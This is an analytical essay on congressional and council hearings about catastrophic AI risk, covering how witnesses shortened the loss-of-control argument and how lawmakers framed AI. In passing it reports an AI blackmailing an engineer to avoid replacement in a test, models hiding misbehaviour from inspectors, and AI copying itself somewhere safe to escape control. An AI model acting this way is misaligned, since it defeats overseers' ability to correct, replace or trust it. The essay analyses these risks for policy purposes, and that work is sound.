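After a hearing, witnesses can also answer written questions, without the time limits on spoken answers. Kennedy asked Altman in writing what Congress should consider when it drafts a law on AI. He had asked something similar at the hearing, and Altman had proposed an agency, licences, safety tests and audits. In his written answer, Altman first pointed out that many laws already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products, and that policymakers in medicine, education and employment were adapting them. He hoped for "a balanced approach".

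This is close to what Montgomery had said when she argued against waiting for a new agency. The two answers are compatible, since a government can enforce old laws and write new ones. In his written reply, Altman started from a more cautious position than the one he had taken in front of the cameras in May, so the reply does not reveal anything he had held back then.

The written answers are also shorter than the page numbers in the official record make them look. According to the contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, Altman's own answers to four senators fill 11 pages, while a single attachment to his reply to Durbin fills 60. Hawley, Graham and Hirono all questioned him about regulation at the hearing but sent him no written questions. The July print lists no written questions for any witness. No senator used them to ask Amodei how large a slowdown he thought necessary,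 or Bengio which systems he would ban.

### A cloned voice in three records

Each kind of record of the May hearing's first minutes loses some information. A viewer of the video has no particular reason to doubt the imitation of Blumenthal's voice until he explains it.

The print introduces the AI-generated audio segment with a bracketed note, so readers know what it is before they read it. The rush transcript by Hendrix puts the speech in quotation marks under Blumenthal's name without any such note, and a reader who stopped there would credit the senator with words that ChatGPT wrote. Neither version can convey how good the imitation was, which was the point of playing it.

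In the print of Altman's answer about his worst fears, he starts to say that "we cause significant", breaks off, and begins again with "we, the field, the technology, the industry". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023), published the same day, quotes him as beginning "My worst fear is that we, the", with one fear instead of several and no false start. Altman may have been about to speak of harm by OpenAI and then spread the responsibility over everyone in the field, or he may just have lost his train of thought. The print marks the break with a dash. Only the recording has the pause and tone of voice that would help a listener decide, and even those might not be enough.

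The printed record can also be wrong on small facts. It includes Blumenthal's slip in dating Altman's time at Y Combinator from 1914, which he corrected at once. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's July volume, he introduces Bengio's institute as "Milo", although the witness list correctly has "Mila". Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether he misspoke or someone misheard him.

### The forums without a recording

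In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, also held closed-door AI Insight Forums. The 6 December forum covered risk, alignment and "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", a more direct title than "Oversight of A.I.", the title of Blumenthal's public hearings.

Participants' written statements are public. Bengio (2023) opened *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* with the speed of progress, and recalled that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. This is easier for a layperson to grasp than the opening of his July text, which described two decades of steady improvement and his Turing Award.

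Without a recording, nobody outside the room can check which parts of the statement he said aloud. He may finally have explained to senators why a machine would resist being turned off. Without cameras, they may have felt freer to admit that they did not understand. The conversation may just as easily have moved on to something else, as it had in July.

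## How witnesses shortened the argument for catastrophic risk

The table below uses recordings and transcripts to show which of the five steps of the loss-of-control argument each of eight witnesses said aloud. It counts answers to questions as well as opening statements. "Argued" means the witness gave some reason or evidence for the step, however weak. "Asserted" means the witness stated the step or plainly took it for granted.

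| Witness | 1. AI may exceed human ability | 2. Nobody can reliably set or check its goals | 3. It would have reason to resist correction | 4. People may lose control | 5. Competition drives developers on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, January 2023 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Asserted |
| Altman, May 2023 | Asserted | Missing | Missing | Asserted | Missing |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Asserted | Argued | Missing | Asserted | Asserted |
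| Bengio, July 2023 | Argued | Asserted | Missing | Asserted | Asserted |
| Russell, July 2023 | Asserted | Argued | Missing | Asserted | Argued |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Argued | Argued | Missing | Asserted | Asserted |
| Beall, June 2025 | Asserted | Unclear | Unclear | Asserted | Asserted |
| Coxon, October 2026 | Argued | Argued | Unclear | Argued | Asserted |

Of the last two rows, Beall's is based mostly on *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a blog post that Zvi Mowshowitz wrote from the video, and Coxon's is based on press reports. Such accounts can show that a witness covered a step but not that he omitted it, so these rows have "Unclear" where a transcript might have justified "Missing".

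Some of the marks are generous. Altman gets credit for step 4 only because he proposed testing whether a model could copy itself off its developer's computers. He cited competition with China as a reason to design regulation carefully, which is nearly the opposite of step 5. Cohen assumed that countries might race, but argued that a shared understanding of the danger would stop them.

Witnesses most often omit the third step, which is also the least familiar of the five. It is missing from five of the six rows based on transcripts, and no other step is missing from more than one. It would still be the most common omission even if Beall and Coxon both explained it.

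One could dispute some of those five marks. Saunders said a system might hide its misbehaviour until after its release, and Russell cited Turing's expectation that machines would take control. Either remark could count as asserting that a system would resist, but only Cohen, of the six witnesses with transcripts, said why it would.

The witnesses said almost as little about step 4. All eight raised the possibility that people might lose control, but only Cohen and Coxon said much about how. Intelligence alone would not guarantee that an AI system could defeat people who own the power stations. Cohen said a system would avoid raising alarm and might first copy itself somewhere safe. Coxon said AI would soon be improving itself too fast for people to follow. Without some explanation of this kind, listeners have to work out for themselves both why a system with a wrong goal would resist people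 and how it would succeed.

### What witnesses offered instead

When Hawley asked what Congress should do right away, Amodei named 2025 and 2026 and explained that he did so "to focus people's minds on the biorisks", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. This was sensible, because a deadline helps Congress rank its many problems. But the date is only an estimate of when a system may have some ability, and a listener still has to infer that harm will follow.

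Jack Clark of Anthropic told the House select committee that he thought AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would be mostly good news if it did what people asked, so the forecast is a warning only when combined with steps 2 and 3 of the argument. Giving a date can also backfire. If the date passes without such AI appearing, listeners may discard the whole argument, although most of it does not depend on the year.

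Listeners can use a probability to judge how seriously the speaker takes the danger and to compare it with other risks, but not to find where they disagree with the speaker. If each of the five steps is 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, the total is about 33 percent, close to the "roughly one in three" that Alex Turner gave the New York City Council, as Gioino reported. A council member who accepted four of those figures but gave step 3 only a 20 percent chance would get a total of about 8 percent. From the totals alone, she and Turner would seem to disagree about the whole argument, even though they disagreed only about step 3.

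By the same arithmetic, Coxon's "more likely than not" would require an average probability of about 87 percent per step. Neither man claimed to have reached his figure this way, and the total probability of disaster can be higher if there are several routes to it. Still, Menin might have learned more by asking OpenAI's witness which step the company doubted than by asking her for an overall probability.

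Comparisons with aviation and nuclear weapons make an unfamiliar danger easier to picture. Amodei asked senators to imagine living a few years after the invention of flying, looking at the big machines and wondering how to tell whether one would crash. He wanted rules that could be updated as people learned more about safety. Aviation became safe this way, but AI can follow the same path only if its early accidents are small enough to learn from. Amodei had said just before this that once people could measure the dangers of AI, "I feel it's all going to work out well." That confidence would be more reasonable about aircraft, because an AI system may hide its faults from inspectors.

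Clark compared AI to cars. He told the House committee that airbags and seat belts had helped manufacturers sell more cars, and that safe AI would sell in the same way. But an airbag protects the person who pays for it. If a company loses control of a very capable system, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the company, so customers have less reason to pay for that kind of safety.

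Bengio borrowed a nuclear comparison from Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal called the comparison apt. The question shows that publishing something can be irreversible, but a regulator would have to find out whether a particular model is like a bomb, and the question does not help with that. Bengio himself said that only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous.

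Witnesses also used credentials in place of argument. Bengio told the senators that he and others had introduced the advances behind modern AI, and he presented his shorter timetable as the view of "many top AI researchers, including myself". This tells a listener that some people who understand the technology are worried. But the listener must also assume that someone who is good at building these systems is good at predicting them, and that other experts would agree. The subcommittee would have heard the opposite conclusion from someone with the same credentials if it had instead invited Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long thought fears of human extinction from AI are greatly exaggerated.

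Credentials are still some help to a senator who cannot assess an argument and has to rely on somebody, because someone with a reputation to protect is a better choice than someone selling a product. When Klobuchar asked about access to social media data, Bengio pointed out that many academics have no commercial ties and "have a reputation to keep", which he thought made them a good yardstick, though not a perfect one.

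By 2026 witnesses could also cite a past incident. Speaking about the break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon told the council that "one day something like this will probably happen again" and added, "Except the AIs will be much more capable" (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). Unlike a forecast, an incident shows that developers can already fail to contain their systems. But the argument assumes, without saying so, that the fault behind the break-in will grow as AIs become more capable. It may, but developers could also get better at correcting it, as they have with many faults in earlier models.

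Some incidents relate directly to step 3. Clark reminded the House committee of a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer was about to replace it with another model. This is much closer to resisting correction than a break-in is, although Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement. An incident is the most useful of the substitutes, because a witness who explains why the system acted as it did supplies the missing reason.

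### One argument at three lengths

Russell used about 500 words of his written testimony to make his point about the goals of language models. He explained that a language model learns by imitating human writing. People write with goals, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. A model that imitates their choice of words may also pick up their goals, as "modes" that something in a conversation can activate.

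Russell cited as evidence the Bing chatbot that Hawley later complained about to Microsoft's Smith. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, went on for pages about its love for a journalist, even when he tried to talk about garden rakes. Russell added that such goals need not be consistent. A model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

Russell made the point aloud in about 25 words, saying that "we don't even know what their objectives are" and that the models probably absorb human goals by imitating people. He kept the mechanism and the qualifier "probably", but left out Sydney and any indication that the goals can come and go. He also made the claim firmer: he had written that language models "may be forming their own objectives", but when speaking he assumed that they have some.

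Three years later, The Korea Times reported a shorter version of the argument from a different witness, Coxon, who told the council, "We don't know how to prevent them from developing goals of their own." This version gives no mechanism or example to help readers decide whether to believe him.

The long version is less alarming than the short ones. Sydney's goal belonged to a single conversation, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then wiping the model's memory of them. Step 3 requires a lasting goal, because a system that forgets its goal has no reason to protect it. A senator who read the full text could have raised this objection with Russell, but nothing in the newspaper sentence would have suggested it.

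Three reports quote the same sentence from Coxon differently. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) says Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity "loses control to these AIs". The Korea Times has "loses control of these AIs", and Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* has "loses control to AI". Losing control *to* a machine suggests that the machine ends up in charge, but someone can lose control *of* a machine without that happening, as when a driver skids on ice. Only a recording can settle which wording Coxon used.

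### Whether shortening is a mistake

The best reason to shorten the argument is that lawmakers need conclusions. They can decide whether to vote for a licence without a theory of why machines resist correction, just as senators vote on dams without checking the engineers' calculations.

A witness who builds up slowly may also run out of time before making the main point. Representative Seth Moulton asked Beall what an international agreement on AI should include. According to thezvi, Beall began with missile systems and autonomous weapons, and his time ran out just after he turned to superintelligence. Beall got another chance at the end of the hearing, which thezvi thought he used well.

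The comparison with dams is limited because engineers broadly agree about how dams fail and have many failed dams to study, while researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control at all. If two researchers give a lawmaker opposite conclusions without their reasons, the lawmaker can only choose which one to believe.

Lawmakers also need reasons in order to choose a remedy. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* also reported Coxon's doubts about a kill switch. A council member could not tell from those doubts alone whether to fund a better switch or drop the idea. Step 3 would help her decide, because it implies that a switch will become less reliable as systems get better at planning.

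Witnesses sometimes leave things out for reasons other than lack of time. Mowshowitz praised much of what Clark told the House committee, but thought he was "holding back key information" that lawmakers needed to understand the situation. He conceded that Clark faced a dilemma. A witness who sounds too alarmed may not be taken seriously, and one who represents an AI company also has to explain why it is building something he considers dangerous. But lawmakers cannot tell from a short statement whether a witness left something out by choice or for lack of time.

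A short statement may not even get its conclusion across. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

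*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) found a similar problem with the climate panel's reports. Members of the public in 24 countries took the panel's verbal forecasts to be closer to even odds than it intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when numerical ranges appeared beside the words.

By that standard, senators learned very little about how likely a disaster was from Altman's "quite wrong" and much more from Saunders's "at least 10 percent." This supports using numbers, but listeners still need reasons. Kent and Budescu were concerned with whether people understand a forecast, and a listener can understand a forecast without being able to tell whether it is any good.

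A witness who has time to give the reason for only one step should probably choose step 3. Lawmakers constantly hear that AI is improving and that companies are racing each other, and many already suspect that nobody fully understands AI. But few would work out for themselves that a machine might resist being shut down simply because it had not finished its task.

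## What lawmakers' questions show about their assumptions

A witness who has time for only part of the argument has to guess which parts lawmakers already believe. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for beliefs that senators and witnesses shared at six hearings Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Four were the hearings with Altman, Amodei, Smith and the former insiders, and the other two were about journalism and election deepfakes. The recordings total 15 hours and include 21 witnesses.

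Leach divided the testimony into statements and grouped them by theme. She concluded that senators had adopted three understandings of AI that technology companies had put forward.

### Benefits, inevitability and nationalism

One assumption is that AI has tremendous potential benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. Leach argues that senators dropped such qualifications and treated the benefits as proven. She thinks this makes any present harm seem worth accepting and hides the question of who will benefit.

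She also found a belief that AI is inevitable. Dally and Senator Booker said the genie was out of the bottle, and Blumenthal predicted that no pause would happen. She argues that this belief lets lawmakers ignore problems that would otherwise force them to make difficult policy.

Leach calls the remaining belief "AI nationalism". On this view, American companies promote the country's values by building AI, so heavy regulation looks foreign. Rijul Gupta, who ran the AI company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Leach also quotes Senator Coons, who worried that Chinese AI would reinforce Communist Party values.

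Together, she argues, these beliefs let the industry influence which kinds of regulation seemed possible.

### How well the evidence supports Leach

Leach seems to have coded the hearings alone, and she does not report checking whether a second reader would find the same themes. She gives examples of each theme but no counts, so readers have to take her word that the themes were frequent.

She also began with a critical theory of how powerful groups shape what other people believe is in their interest, and she looked for understandings that relied on familiar ideas of progress or on the industry's view of the public good. A researcher who looks for these will probably find them, and may miss others. Her list omits distrust of large technology companies, for example, which was arguably also a shared understanding. In May 2023, Booker spent much of his time worrying about how few companies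 controlled the technology, and Hawley had similar fears.

Some of her details are wrong. She writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of whom spoke for technology companies. Adding Marcus and Bengio, whom she classifies under both academia and industry, would bring the total to ten, but both came to warn senators about what companies were building. She also places a remark by Dally at the first hearing, although he testified at the third.

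Her selective quotations are a bigger problem. To show that senators accepted the promise of AI, she quotes Durbin calling its potential "enormous", but the Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows that he then called the danger "profound, as well". She quotes Booker's excitement about the future but leaves out his next sentence, which was about the destructiveness of recent technologies. Blumenthal's remark about "enormously productive uses" continued, "we haven't really talked about them much", which suggests that benefits had not dominated the hearing.

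The order of events doesn't support her account very well either. Durbin and Blumenthal both mentioned the benefits in May 2023 before any witness had spoken. Booker used the genie metaphor four months before Dally, and Coons raised Chinese values at an earlier hearing than Gupta's. Senators may still have got these ideas from the industry, since Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for also meeting senators privately, but the recordings can't show what anyone said there.

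Leach also claims that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to take a licence away, and Blumenthal later proposed licences with Hawley. Whatever Altman's motives, a licence that an agency can withdraw limits a company's power.

### Whom the subcommittee invited

The witness list is better evidence of industry influence than the quotations. *How Are Politicians Informed* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. Corporations and trade associations supplied about 15 percent of the witnesses, federal agencies 25 percent, and universities and think tanks 8 percent.

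At the hearings Leach studied, about half the witnesses represented businesses, counting three from the media industry. About a third came from universities or research centres, and none from a federal agency. The comparison with committee averages is rough because those averages cover every subject over six decades, and no federal agency was in charge of AI. Still, senators heard from businesses far more than committees usually do.

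The chair makes the final decision on most invitations. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite more researchers and officials when they are exploring a subject, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups when they have a specific bill to consider. Blumenthal's subcommittee was exploring a subject, so its academic witnesses fit this pattern better than its company witnesses do.

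Congress also has less in-house technical advice than it once did. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on emerging technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees which had relied most on Congress's internal advice invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses afterwards, though one might have expected them to invite more to fill the gap. Perhaps a committee needs some expertise of its own to know which outside experts to call.

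Senators' questions depend partly on which witnesses testify. Blackburn could ask Altman about songs because his company had released a music generator. The subcommittee had not invited a government scientist, so senators could not ask one whether OpenAI's tests were any good.

### Present harms and future ones

Leach faults the hearings for neglecting the harms that AI already causes, such as environmental damage, discrimination and scams. People who worry about extinction have nearly the opposite complaint. In May 2023 Marcus remarked on how little long-term risk had come up in that day's hearing.

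The hearing record supports Marcus more than Leach. Senators asked about false election information, copyright, privacy and manipulation. Senator Alex Padilla asked whether companies would neglect people who do not speak English, as he said social media companies had done. But Leach is right about the environment. The climate came up mostly as a problem AI might help solve, and the energy used to train models was mentioned only in passing.

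Both complaints can be justified, because many questions were about harms that seemed a year or two away, such as deception in the 2024 election. Leach doubts that AI will ever live up to the companies' promises, so she would spend less of a hearing on the distant future. If she is wrong, future dangers deserve more time than she would give them.

Like many safety advocates, she thinks Blumenthal was wrong to treat a pause as impossible, especially since he thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away and since experts had asked for a pause. People can want to slow the companies down because of what they are doing now or because of what they may build.

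### What senators compared AI with

Thirteen senators spoke in May 2023, nine Democrats and four Republicans. The table shows who mentioned some of the main subjects, however briefly.

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social media as a warning or comparison | Blumenthal, Booker, Coons, Durbin, Klobuchar, Ossoff, Padilla, Welch | Graham, Hawley |
| Elections | Blumenthal, Coons, Hirono, Klobuchar | Hawley |
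| Children | Blumenthal, Durbin, Ossoff | Graham |
| Lost jobs | Blumenthal, Hirono (as a joke) | Hawley |
| Support for a new agency | Booker, Durbin, Welch | Graham |
| Doubts that an agency would work | Blumenthal | Hawley |
| Human extinction | Blumenthal (quoting Altman) | Kennedy |

The table includes only four Republicans, so it is weak evidence about party differences, but senators from both parties raised each of these subjects. Ten of the thirteen senators brought up social media. Blackburn did not, but she too cited an earlier technology, warning Altman that "we've lived through Napster", the file-sharing service that had cost musicians money.

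Much of the regret was about Section 230, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Durbin said Congress had given a new industry "breathing space" and that he was unhappy with the result. Graham described a mother who complains three times to a company that people are using its app to bully her child. The company does nothing, the child kills herself, and the mother cannot sue. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed this must not happen again.

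Altman said he did, and that Section 230 was not "even the right framework" for AI. Marcus pointed out that a platform reproduces what other people write, whereas a chatbot generates its own text. That is a good reason to hold an AI company responsible for what its chatbot produces. But Marcus later said that nobody knew for certain whether Section 230 covered AI.

Senators compared AI with social media and sensibly concluded that Congress should act before the industry becomes too established to change. This applies even more strongly to loss of control over AI, where there may be no second chance. But senators also pictured AI's harms as like those of social media, where a company profits by holding people's attention, the damage builds up over years, and victims could sue if the law allowed it. None of this has to be true of a system that escapes its operators. The company would not profit,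 and the damage might be too sudden or too great for a court to remedy.

Altman could also answer the comparison easily. When Hawley worried about AI that captures people's attention, Altman replied that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use ChatGPT less. He gave Ossoff much the same answer about children. These answers may have been reassuring about screen time, but a company can lose control of a model just as easily whether it sells subscriptions or advertisements.

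Blumenthal interpreted Altman's extinction warning as one about jobs, which fits this pattern because job losses were a familiar danger. Hawley also had a current example of that danger in IBM's reported plan to replace 7,800 workers with AI. Similarly, Blumenthal's proposal for something like nutrition labels came from consumer protection. Such a label helps buyers choose a more accurate chatbot but does not protect people who never use one.

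### Faith in an agency

Senators who wanted a new agency often had a low opinion of Congress. Graham wanted one "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and joked that this would be easy to create. Durbin said the Senate was designed to slow things down. Welch thought Congress could not possibly keep up with technology, and noted that it had created commissions when railways and Wall Street were out of control.

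Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, was less hopeful. He said Congress could create ten agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He thought government regulation had produced five failures for every success.

Supporters of an agency also assumed that somebody would know what it should check. Kennedy asked Altman if there were people qualified to run one, and Altman offered to send recommendations. The offer, which may have been helpful, shows how easily an agency could depend on the industry from its first day. The problem is worse for loss of control, because even the companies lack reliable tests to share.

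Hawley preferred lawsuits, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman thought that people already could. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade, and Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought lawsuits would be slower than Congress. Hawley argued that the threat of a huge claim can change a company's behaviour long before a court rules.

### Other chambers and later years

Lawmakers in other legislatures started from different assumptions. British MPs at least tested Cohen's argument. Members of the European Parliament talked mostly about surveillance, rights and competitiveness, and the US House members at the April 2026 roundtable mostly expressed familiar fears.

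A committee's task probably explains its questions better than whether it belongs to the House or the Senate. The European Parliament had a vote on facial recognition coming up, and a House committee on competition with China will naturally ask about China.

Lawmakers' questions also varied with the date. Blumenthal began with elections in July 2023, the Commerce Committee cared more about China in 2025, and senators asked about liability after the break-ins of July 2026. Hawley had suggested liability as an answer three years earlier and now applied it to a new danger.

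### Speaking to voters

Staff help prepare many questions, and Senator Hirono described AI experiments her staff had done for the May 2023 hearing. Members may also be speaking more to voters than to the witness when they ask a question.

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, Park measured grandstanding in more than a million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Grandstanding meant praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question designed to embarrass a witness. She paid online workers to compare pairs of passages and choose the one with more grandstanding, then trained software on their choices and used it to score every statement from 0 to 100.

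The House minority party grandstanded more than the majority in all ten Congresses, eight with Democrats in the minority and two with Republicans. Park also found that the same member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority, or about 1.3 points higher if the other party also held the presidency. These effects are modest, since members' scores typically varied by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another. Her explanation is that members who cannot pass laws try to please voters with speeches instead.

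Park found that House committee chairs grandstanded less than other members. If the same is true in the Senate, Blumenthal's questions as chair in 2023 may be better evidence of what he wanted to know than his mockery of the White House commitments in 2026, when he was in the minority. But the finding may not apply to senators, who face voters much less often.

*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. The May 2023 hearing was officially about rules for AI, but senators spent much of it describing problems.

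Grandstanding may also win votes. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quoted Park's finding that members who grandstand more than in the previous Congress tend to gain votes. But grandstanding can be sincere. Under Park's definition, a senator who says that AI companies need a licence, and means it, is still grandstanding. A speech aimed at voters is also useful evidence of what a politician thinks voters fear, and in 2023 politicians evidently did not think voters feared a machine that resists correction.

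### Better evidence of belief

Follow-up questions are harder to prepare in advance, so they reveal more about what a lawmaker has understood. When Kennedy interrupted Montgomery, he showed that he wanted something he could put into a law. When Altman said "we don't see that yet" about a reason to pause, Hawley asked, "You don't see what yet?" This led Altman to concede that training a model might become dangerous. Hawley then turned to Montgomery without asking how training might become dangerous.

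When a senator doesn't follow up on a remark, that is weaker evidence of their assumptions, because a senator with seven minutes may run out of time. The evidence is stronger when several senators in a row pass over the same remark, as they did when Altman said the technology could go "quite wrong".

Bills are better evidence of priorities than questions, since a sponsor has to choose what to include. Blumenthal and Hawley had added loss of control to their plans by 2025, which is stronger evidence that they had come to take the danger seriously than any single question. But senators also use AI hearings to promote bills they already have. Klobuchar asked Altman about local newspapers because she and Kennedy had a bill to help them bargain with technology companies. When Marcus agreed that AI would make things harder for local news, she thanked him for making the argument for "why we have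 to mark up this bill again in June".

Sponsoring a bill requires little commitment, and voting for one in committee can require little too. The week before the May 2023 hearing, the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved four bills about the abuse of children online. A final vote has more consequences, but the bill may cover too many things for the vote to show what members thought about any one of them. The European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, for example, is poor evidence that members believed losing control of AI was a danger, or even noticed that the law covered it.

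A vote on a single amendment, such as one requiring tests of whether a model resists being shut down, would be more informative. A vote on a regulator's budget would be better still. As Blumenthal pointed out, an agency without money or scientists cannot do much, and a senator who votes to pay for them has to give up something else.
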